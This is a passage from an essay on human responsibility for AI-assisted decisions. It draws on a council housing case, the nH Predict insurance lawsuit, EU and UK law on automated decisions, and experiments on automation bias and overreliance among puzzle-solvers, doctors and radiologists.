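Always following the AI gives 90 in every row. As the errors overlap more, the officer can gain less by overriding the AI, and her agreement with it is weaker evidence that a decision is right. In the bottom row, she never catches a mistake, because she is wrong whenever the AI is.

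Even someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to have the officer form a view before she sees the page. If she reads the page first, she may pick up its mistakes, and her agreement will then add little. Researchers test how strong that influence is by deliberately supplying wrong AI answers in experiments.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

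Two of the experiments illustrate this. When the task was to identify fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. The AI helped, but people would have done better by accepting all its answers. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. MIT Sloan's account of the research also lists creating content among the tasks where combining people and AI is most promising.

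The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so as a measure of how well people work with AI they are mainly of historical interest. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which could help or hurt the combined performance of people and AI. A better AI leaves fewer mistakes for a person to catch. If the AI in the housing example were right in 98% of cases and the officer still in 80%, with independent errors, she would be right in only about one in thirteen of their disagreements.

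Forecasting provides more recent evidence on people and AI working separately, and forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare its professional forecasters with AI "bots". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions.

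A tie does not show that the two are equally good, and when Wilson ranked forecasters individually, professionals took the top four places. But results from another test are broadly consistent with the tie. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

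These results do not support trusting AI in general. A team made up of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. The fact that the best bots matched the professionals is therefore not a good reason to rely on a randomly chosen one. A professional may still benefit from consulting a bot that is only equally accurate, because the two can make different mistakes.

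### Trusting a check that nobody could do by hand

People can also accept an AI's answer because it has passed a reliable check, whatever the AI's track record. For example, an AI might write a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

A proof of 17 million lines would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. But if several groups independently ran the computer checks and found no errors, mathematicians would have excellent grounds for accepting the result, even though nobody had read every line.

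People would still have to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture and that the checking software is sound, but both are much easier than reading the proof. A mathematician who has done this, or who trusts the people who did, is not careless in believing the theorem and can give a good reason for her belief. She may still have no idea why the theorem is true, so she would lack what Hills calls understanding.

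Checking an AI's proof is a stronger basis for reliance than the AI's track record. Knowing that an AI is right nine times in ten doesn't tell the officer whether it is right about the man in front of her. A successful check shows that the particular proof is correct, even if the AI that produced it usually makes mistakes.

In the housing case, software could check only that every quotation on the page appears in the file, and perhaps that the page mentions every medical report. It could not check whether those facts show that the man would cope about as well as anybody else, because the law leaves that to the council's judgement. The officer would have to rely on the system's record for that part.

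### Choices about values

A single accuracy figure gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI makes 10 mistakes, all of them wrongful refusals of vulnerable people. The officer makes 20, of which 4 are wrongful refusals and 16 are wrongful acceptances, which give priority to people who do not qualify. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful acceptance should prefer the officer, since her mistakes add up to 28 and the AI's to 30. No one can determine from a record of past cases whether it is three times as bad.

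Defenders of reliance can reply that people should make that choice openly and then have the system apply it. This seems better than leaving each officer to strike her own balance, possibly without noticing. But the reply is limited in the housing case, because somebody must decide which past applicants were vulnerable before accuracy can be measured, and careful officers may disagree about that. If an AI agreed with a panel of senior officers 90% of the time, this would be evidence that it matches their judgement, which could itself be wrong.

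Raz also accepted that some decisions matter partly because a person makes them herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a present for a parent, where following a friend's instructions might produce a better present but miss the point. This exception protects people's control over their own lives, so it does not obviously apply to the officer, who is deciding about somebody else's life. If she has a claim to use her own judgement, it probably comes from the role the council gave her.

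### Unusual cases

An officer may know something about one applicant that the system does not. For example, she might have spoken to the man's sister that morning and learned that the sister is about to move abroad. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise", because a person without general expertise can still spot an authority's error if she has special information about the case. Quigley argues that this makes it impossible to specify in advance the areas where people should defer.

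A defender of reliance would naturally reply that she should add the information to the file and run the system again. If it still recommends refusal because of the sister's support, she has a clear reason to override it. The defender can welcome such overrides because they rest on evidence the AI lacked or failed to use.

Deciding whether to override the system is harder when a case merely feels unusual. The officer may have noticed something real that she can't put into words, or she may just find the applicant sympathetic. The worked example suggests that the council could find out over time by recording her overrides and checking how often later evidence supports them. Until then, she should be more willing to override when she can name a fact that the system missed.

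### Unknown track records

The argument so far depends on the officer knowing how accurate the system is, but in the housing case she does not. She knows that the page is well written and that her employer bought the software. If the system is more accurate than she is, she will make better decisions by following it, but it is hard to see how she owns those decisions if she had no good reason to think it was more accurate.

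Raz said that an authority must be knowable to the people under it, who need reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Kirby argues that Raz needs this condition if following an authority is to count as self-reliance, although other parts of Raz's work appear to reject it. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises the theory, questioning whether people can meet the condition. An officer using an AI system would find it especially hard to meet, since her main source of information about the system may be the firm selling it. Hardwig says that a layperson should worry more than an expert about whether a source is biased, because she cannot test its arguments herself.

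Defenders can fairly point out that the officer's own accuracy is usually unknown too, so we shouldn't assume that an untested person is safer than an untested machine. London's answer is to test both on the same task. But the defenders' point doesn't justify deferring to the machine before anyone has run those tests. The officer need not run them herself, since the council that chose the system is better placed to do it. She does need to know what the tests covered, whether they included people with histories like this applicant's, and whether the supplier has changed the system since.

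### The applicant's claim to reasons

Suppose the tests are excellent and the officer knows them well. The man asks why the council thinks he is not vulnerable, and she says the system is right in 90% of cases. That is her true reason for the decision, but she could give it to every applicant, whether the system recommended refusal or acceptance. He does not learn from it how the council interpreted his psychiatrist's report, so he cannot show that the council misread it.

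Defenders can reasonably reply that the man most needs the correct decision. An officer who explains her decisions well but is wrong twice as often as the system would leave more vulnerable people without a home. Patients make a similar trade-off when they take a drug that works for reasons nobody fully understands. If the man had to choose between the officer and the more accurate system before knowing anything about his own case, he might well choose the system.

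That is a good argument for letting the AI influence the decision, but the applicant still has a claim to an explanation. A patient can usually refuse the drug, and will often find out whether it worked. The applicant has to live with the council's refusal, and his main protection against being one of the ten mistakes is to challenge the grounds for it. Under English homelessness law, the council is also expected to explain why it preferred some evidence to the rest, and an accuracy rate does not explain that.

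The officer could ask the AI to write out grounds specific to his case, check them against the file and send them to him. That would meet the permissive view's requirements. But if she could not judge whether the grounds were sound and signed because of the system's track record, that record would still be her real reason, and to be honest she would have to say so in the letter.

Relying on AI is easier to defend when it answers a narrower question within the decision. Suppose doctors had shown that a system predicts relapse in people with severe depression better than psychiatrists do. The officer could tell the man what the system predicted for him, why she trusted the prediction over a two-year-old report, and how she weighed it alongside his sister's visits. He could dispute the information the system used or bring newer medical evidence. The officer would still have to decide whether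 he was vulnerable.

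## The case for holding organisations responsible

The council chose the AI system, decided how many cases the housing officer would handle, and told her that each decision was hers. If it left her too little time to read a sixty-page file, telling her to "own" the refusal mostly determines who will be blamed. On this view, the council owes the applicant most of the explanation, though the officer must still give him an honest account of her part in the decision.

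### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can similarly protect the system, at her own expense, by absorbing the blame for its failures even if she had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with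 a pipe that clogged.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their flying time monitoring a computer. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

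Elish is writing about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and she does not claim that operators are blameless. Operators also do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer got the blame, partly because investigators had months to look into the causes before the story became public.

The housing officer had more control than the pilots, because nobody was about to die and she could open the file containing the psychiatrist's report. If her workload made opening the file unrealistic, her position was closer to theirs.

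*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies therefore make faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can promise that a person will check the output and so adopt a tool that it could not defend on its merits. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can say that the person should have caught the mistake. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man in 2020 because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work.

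Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve that case before the agency adopts the tool. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the human overseers. A council could do part of this with a small test before buying the system. It could give officers some summaries that leave out an important medical report and count how many officers notice. If most of them miss the omission, the council can't honestly present their signatures as a safeguard.

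### The nH Predict case

A dispute over American health insurance shows how hard it can be to find out who made a decision. nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of earlier patients in a database of six million. The company behind it, naviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage insurers, which are private companies that run publicly funded health plans. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

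In 2019, before that purchase, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained records showing that naviHealth's staff repeatedly referred to the estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for care. A naviHealth medical director then cited it when asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer qualify. Two days later her insurer, Security Health Plan, denied further coverage, and it stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month showed that she could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that it owed her thousands of dollars.

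The records show that the medical director cited the estimate, but not what the director would have decided without it. The insurer declined to discuss the case on privacy grounds.

STAT's reporters also obtained internal documents from after UnitedHealth's purchase. In 2022, naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1%. The company measured this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for about 101 days between them.

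In principle, this leaves a little room for exceptions. A group representing nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom the algorithm projected a stay of 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Under a 1% target, extending that one stay would use up the allowance on 1,600 projected days. That is about 94 patients if the average projection is 17 days and none of them leave early.

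Case managers ran the algorithm, assembled the medical records and recommended either more care or a denial. A physician employed by naviHealth made the final decision. One case manager had 27 patients at a time, and had recently had 40. When staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. When families shouted at her about losing their funding, she told them she was only a messenger and that a physician would decide.

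UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. The company said that medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that the company did not apply it to individual patients' care. A senior manager said that naviHealth trained its physicians to read every document in a case and had not known of the complaint that one did not.

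The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence about how managers enforced it is weaker, because it comes mainly from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. Several of these employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how the company applied it.

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians, and that it knew the results were inaccurate because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the "90% error rate" quoted on social media comes from the lawsuit and covers only denials that patients appealed. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to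 about 20 appeals, of which patients would win about 18, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the company denied that AI determines whether members can receive nursing care and said that physicians decide. The judge later described the company as denying "any use" of nH Predict, but the passage he cited does not deny all use. The contents list of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) includes a section on how care coordinators used nH Predict.

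The court has not yet decided who is right. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and decided which claims could go ahead. He dismissed five because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two based on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding whether each denial was medically reasonable.

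In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works. The order, as quoted in National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), covers whether the company designed the tool "to supplant physician decision-making". Lawyers disagree about what else the order covers. National Law Review reports that the judge refused the request for records of employee incentives, but ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that the company must produce performance reviews and pay data.

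ArentFox Schiff also describes a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive, but the insurer introduced a new contractor and a new algorithm together, so the increase alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered. The case was still in pre-trial stages in September 2026, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until mid-October to disclose their experts.

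UnitedHealth's defence depends on whether its physicians made the decisions themselves. If they did, they should be able to explain each denial by the patient's condition, without mentioning the projected date. If they mostly approved what reached them, their signatures made an automated decision look like a doctor's, which is the kind of false reassurance Green describes.

### What the law assigns to whom

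Medicare's regulators responded by putting duties on the insurers. They told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for human oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that developed it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article puts a duty on the employee who oversees the system.

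High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act would probably cover a system like the one in the housing case if an EU city used it, though it does not bind an English council. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check which date now applies.

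The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person affected. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

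The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender her credit score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general answer, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled differently, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender would have had no detailed explanation to give.

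The ruling places the duty on the organisation that has the information, and gives more weight to what the human does than to her job title. By the same reasoning, a housing recommendation that officers almost always follow could count as the decision, even though an officer signs every letter. But the ruling does not bind UK courts, and a court would have to look at how officers used the recommendations in practice.

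The UK has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of things such as a person's health or behaviour. The Act relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions but keeps a stricter one for decisions that use sensitive information, including health data.

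This matters to the housing applicant because the page about him is based on his psychiatric history. If the officer's signature did not count as meaningful involvement, the council may have made a kind of decision the law allows only under narrow conditions. The council therefore has a legal reason of its own to make sure she can be meaningfully involved in the decision.

### What a person needs before others can fairly demand an explanation

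Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, connect responsibility with control. In their account of "meaningful human control", people must understand what a system is doing, have adequate time to act, and be able to reject its output and have their own choice take effect. Together with Article 26 and the naviHealth employees' complaints, this suggests five conditions. It is fair to demand that someone explain a decision as her own if she had:

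- enough time to examine the case as well as the output;
- access to the evidence, including what the organisation knows about the system's errors;
- the competence to judge that evidence;
- the authority to disagree and have her decision stand; and
- no penalty for disagreeing in good faith.

By their own account, naviHealth's case managers did not meet most of these conditions, through no fault of their own. They were licensed therapists, so they had the competence. But they could recommend more care, not approve it, they had too many patients, and they feared discipline if stays ran long. The physicians had the authority to decide, so it would be fair to ask more of them if they also had time to read the files.

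The housing officer had twelve other cases waiting. If each file is sixty pages long and she needs two minutes a page, reading all thirteen would take 26 hours. She could reasonably do that over two weeks, but not in a day. So whether she had enough time depended on the deadlines the council set.

She had evidence about the applicant but none about the system. If the council had known that its summaries tended to leave out older medical reports and had not told her, it would be unfair to blame her for failing to look for that mistake. She is presumably competent to apply homelessness law, but judging an AI summary is a different skill, and the council would need to train her in it.

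She formally has the authority to disagree, because the council cannot send the refusal until she signs it. It is harder for an outsider to see whether she can use that authority without being penalised. Her manager might question officers who accept more applicants than the system recommends. Even a form that asks for written reasons only when an officer overrides the system makes it easier to agree. The council could fix this by asking for reasons in both cases.

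These conditions limit how much others can fairly blame her, but they do not excuse her from telling the truth. If she had only twenty minutes, she can say so, and also say that she never opened the psychiatrist's report. Others can fairly ask whether she warned anyone that she was signing refusals without reading the files. If she had a free afternoon and didn't open the file, she cannot blame her workload.

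### Can shared responsibility leave nobody answerable?

Critics can object that moving responsibility to the organisation lets everyone in it escape blame. Elish recounts that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 as an example. So many programmers and executives had a part in the machine that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible.

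The nH Predict case shows how this could happen without anyone lying. The case manager says a physician decides, and the physician relies on what the case manager recorded. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson says the predictions "are estimates only". Each statement might be true, and the patient could still find nobody who had weighed her condition and could say why her care should end. An organisation also has no reasons beyond those of the people in it. If no officer considered whether the homeless man was vulnerable, the council cannot make up for that by accepting responsibility in general terms.

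The objection is a strong argument against replacing personal duties with organisational ones, but the two can coexist. Finding the council at fault for the workload does not reduce the officer's fault for ignoring a file she had time to read, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. British finance already works roughly like this. Lawyers writing for Mondaq observe that responsibility for AI systems is often scattered across a firm's technology, compliance and risk teams, but they expect regulators to hold both the firm and its relevant senior managers responsible. Professional engineers also remain personally responsible for the work they seal, whoever employs them.

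The two kinds of duty can coexist in practice only if each person knows which questions she must answer. The officer should answer for what she read, how she weighed it and why she signed. A named manager should answer for why the council bought the system, how it tested the system, and how much time it gave officers to check the results. If no manager is named, a complaint about the system is likely to go to the officer, because hers is the only name on the letter.

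## Do people notice when AI has replaced their own judgement?

On the permissive view, the housing officer may adopt the AI's reasons if she checks them first. This assumes she will notice when she hasn't really checked them. People who put most of the responsibility on the council make a similar assumption, because they still want an honest account of her part in the decision. Her account will be wrong if she believes she weighed the psychiatrist's evidence when she only read the page.

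Most experiments on this question test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, because researchers can plant a mistake and count how many people accept it. It is harder to test whether people know a conclusion came from the AI rather than their own thinking. The best evidence on that comes from memory studies.

### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to short puzzles. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs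 10.

Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a university laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and the table shows what they then did with its answer.

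| Experiment | Followed the AI when it was right | Rejected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 20.2% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 25.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 27.7% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% |

The time limit in the second experiment lowered people's accuracy on puzzles without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct, much better than people did alone with unlimited time, but 12.1% when it was wrong. The time limit did not clearly change how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. But in pooled data from the three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, compared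 with 19.7% across all conditions.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others and followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. When they asked for advice and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time. The experiment introduced the money and the feedback together, so it can't show which of them helped. The housing officer gets neither a bonus for correct decisions nor immediate feedback, and in many cases she will never learn whether a refusal was correct.

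Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without it. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points, to roughly 51%, because the chatbot was right about half the time. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. This is the closest that Shaw and Nave come to showing that people did not notice the errors. People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer.

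People who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's mistakes more often. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer as a sign of cognitive surrender, but people might do it for other reasons. A participant may have knowingly taken the chatbot's word for it because the puzzle bored her and chatbots are usually good at puzzles. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants whether they had done this. Another participant may have thought about the puzzle, arrived at the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so this must have been fairly common. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the fact that people followed about 80%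 of its wrong answers.

### Giving up "I don't know"

An officer who can't tell from a file whether the applicant is vulnerable should make further inquiries before deciding. But she may not realise this if the page seems to settle the question.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this with 3,132 people in five experiments. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and people could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

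In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the experiments with no money at stake, AI access reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the AI must therefore have done more than fill gaps in what people knew. Some people gave the AI's wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

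In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second and third of these, those participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question. The third also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
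|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder each time | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money had at most a small effect on how often people declined, and the effect was about as large with AI as without it. The researchers had expected money to make people decline more often, and AI to weaken that effect. Money more clearly helped people with AI get more answers right. In the two experiments where they had to ask for advice, money also led them to ask less often.

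Under these payment rules, it makes sense to answer only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake were right 16% of the time, wrong 76% and declined to answer 8%. They would lose an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI would lose about half a cent, mainly because they knew when to decline.

The version that showed the AI's answer automatically is closest to the housing case, because the officer receives the page whether or not she wants it. But she can check the page against a file, whereas few people could check the colour of a turtle from memory. The researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up.

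These results, like Shaw and Nave's, are clearer evidence of misplaced confidence than of confusion about where an answer came from. Anyone who copied an answer they doubted would presumably have reported low confidence, so many participants seem to have believed the AI. But those who clicked a button to get its advice surely knew, at least at the time, that they had asked for it.

### Doctors and AI advice

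Professional work is very different from puzzles and film trivia, because professionals know the subject and have more reason to care about the result. Experiments with doctors suggest that expertise helps but does not solve the problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

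*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

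Doctors given AI advice with planted errors scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors given AI advice without them. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the first group's cases contained an error, so the harm in those cases was presumably greater than the average suggests. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measured the harm done by bad advice and did not test whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

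A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic-light rating and a score for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings and scores from three other language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. So doctors can use a warning about a particular case, but here the warning didn't come from their own judgement. A housing officer given similar warnings would be relying on other AI systems to know when to stop relying on the first one.

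All these researchers chose the errors themselves, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a system's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

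The AI raised the doctors' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the cited passages seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

This is awkward for the permissive view, because these doctors did much of what it recommends. They formed an opinion first, then checked whether the AI's sources supported its answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that shows the answer is correct. The housing page could mislead a careful officer in the same way. If it cited the council's medical adviser for the claim that the applicant would cope, she would find a genuine opinion that the applicant's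 condition is manageable, which is a different claim.

The result rests on few cases, though, and the researchers did not control which wrong answers came with convincing passages, so those questions may have been harder. The same kind of check also helped doctors correct their mistakes. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor adopted the AI's answer 77% of the time if a passage seemed to support it, but 34% if none did.

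### Does fluent text lower people's guard?

Shaw and Nave think people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. NEJM Clinician calls the danger for doctors a "fluency trap". Their explanation is plausible, because a muddled summary prompts questions that a polished one may not.

None of these experiments tested this explanation, because none varied how fluent the AI's answers were. A study could test it by giving people the same wrong answer in either polished or clumsy prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that their results may instead arise because people simply trust AI, or because they feel that answering is less risky once they have an answer in front of them.

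The radiologists' results show that people can rely too much on a machine even without fluent prose. The suggestions they followed were only categories from a standard scale for rating mammograms. An answer's appearance can still matter. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted AI answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. But that research measured non-experts' reported trust, and people do not always act on what they say.

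A council should therefore not expect to solve the problem by making its AI write less smoothly. If officers rely on the AI's text mainly because it gives them an answer, they may rely on it just as much when it is badly written.

### Remembering whose idea it was

The applicant's adviser will probably ask the officer for her reasons days or weeks after she signed. By then, the officer may have forgotten which reasons came from the AI.

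Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether 184 people could remember which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI help. Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences, and did the rest alone. About a week later, the researchers showed them their sentences, mixed with some they had never seen, and asked whether each idea and each sentence had come from the participant alone or with AI help.

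| Who produced what | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person did both | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI helped with the idea, person wrote the sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person had the idea, AI helped with the sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI helped with both | 79.3% | 89.2% |

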